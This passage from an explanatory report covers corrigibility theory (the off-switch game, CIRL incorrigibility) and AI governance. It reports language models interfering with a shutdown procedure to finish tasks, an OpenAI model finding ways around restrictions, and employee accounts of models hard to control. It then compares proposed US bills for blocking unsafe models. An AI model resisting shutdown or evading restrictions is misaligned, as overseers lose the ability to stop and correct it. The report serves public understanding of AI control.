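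Carey made a related point in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018). CIRL is the broader theory behind the game, in which a machine learns what people want by watching them. If the designers leave the true human preference out of the possibilities the machine considers, it can become confident in a wrong answer and ignore an instruction to shut down. Yudkowsky has argued that the machine's uncertainty is temporary in any case. Once it has learned all it can from people, it gains nothing from further human input, and any remaining mistake in its picture of their wishes becomes permanent.

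The model also includes no penalty for asking the overseer. If the delay lowers the payoff by 2, deferring to even a perfect overseer is only as good as acting without asking. The X-15's limit cycle left 17 seconds to intervene, and an agent that takes thousands of small actions cannot wait for a person to approve each one.

It is less clear whether any of this applies to current AI, because the game describes a machine that calculates expected values, and trained networks may not work that way. In 2025 Palisade Research found that some language models interfered with a shutdown procedure in order to finish a set of tasks. They did this far less often when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. The behaviour is worrying, but the cause could be training that rewards finishing tasks rather than any calculation about the off switch.

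For simple systems, the better answer is to put the switch out of the machine's reach, so that shutting it down doesn't depend on its consent. Fallback controllers work on this principle. It gets harder to rely on as systems become better at finding ways around restrictions, as OpenAI's long-running model did. For such systems, the theory is most useful as a warning. It gives designers a reason to preserve a machine's uncertainty about what people want, but it doesn't guarantee that a trained network will have any.

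### Release, keep internal or stop training

On 24 November 2026 Mills reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest unreleased models could be released safely. According to these sources, the models were far more powerful than anything on sale and were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. The sources were anonymous, and there were too few of them to show how common the view was among thousands of staff. But the companies' own reports from that summer describe broadly similar control failures.

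The employees disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problems had technical solutions, in which case a delay might be enough. Others wanted to reserve the strongest models for internal use, and perhaps sell products based on them in fields such as science and mathematics. A third group thought the companies should stop training new models.

When a company keeps a model internal, fewer people can misuse it, and the company can withdraw it without disrupting customers, as OpenAI did when it paused its long-running model. But that model caused trouble during internal use, and the summer's incidents happened in testing. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. Keeping models internal also gives outsiders less chance to find problems and gives a few companies abilities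 that nobody else has.

Stopping training is the only one of these options that avoids creating a more capable model to control. It also sacrifices the most, because the company gives up whatever the next model could do, including any help with safety research. A company that stops alone may fall behind competitors who continue. Anthropic used a version of this argument in August, when it called for a "lawful, verifiable" way for the whole industry to coordinate its pace. The argument is reasonable, but it is convenient for a company that wants to keep training, and some of Mills's sources feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

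OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Neither company told Mills that it would stop training.

### Powers to block a model

California could act on Waymo within five days of the second incident because the company already needed a permit that the DMV could modify. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model. The US Congress has passed no comparable law, though it had several proposals by December 2026.

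In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would impose a duty of care on AI companies, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws. In October, a discussion draft of a bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers leaked. Hashim (2026), a critic of the draft, wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that it would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than under existing law.

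The proposals had become stronger by 4 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three of them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Main sponsor | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan | The least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards |
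| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators work inside AI companies, and the government can require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Hashim and colleagues consider the MONITOR Act's licensing system effectively a formal version of what the Trump administration was already doing. Of the three approaches, a licence is the closest to California's permit for Waymo, because it requires the developer to show that a model is safe.

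A power to block releases would not by itself cover a model that a company uses only internally. If companies respond to stricter rules by keeping their strongest models to themselves, a regulator that acts at release might never rule on those models. The SAFE AI Act comes closer to addressing this, because evaluators inside a company could see a model before anyone proposed to release it, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
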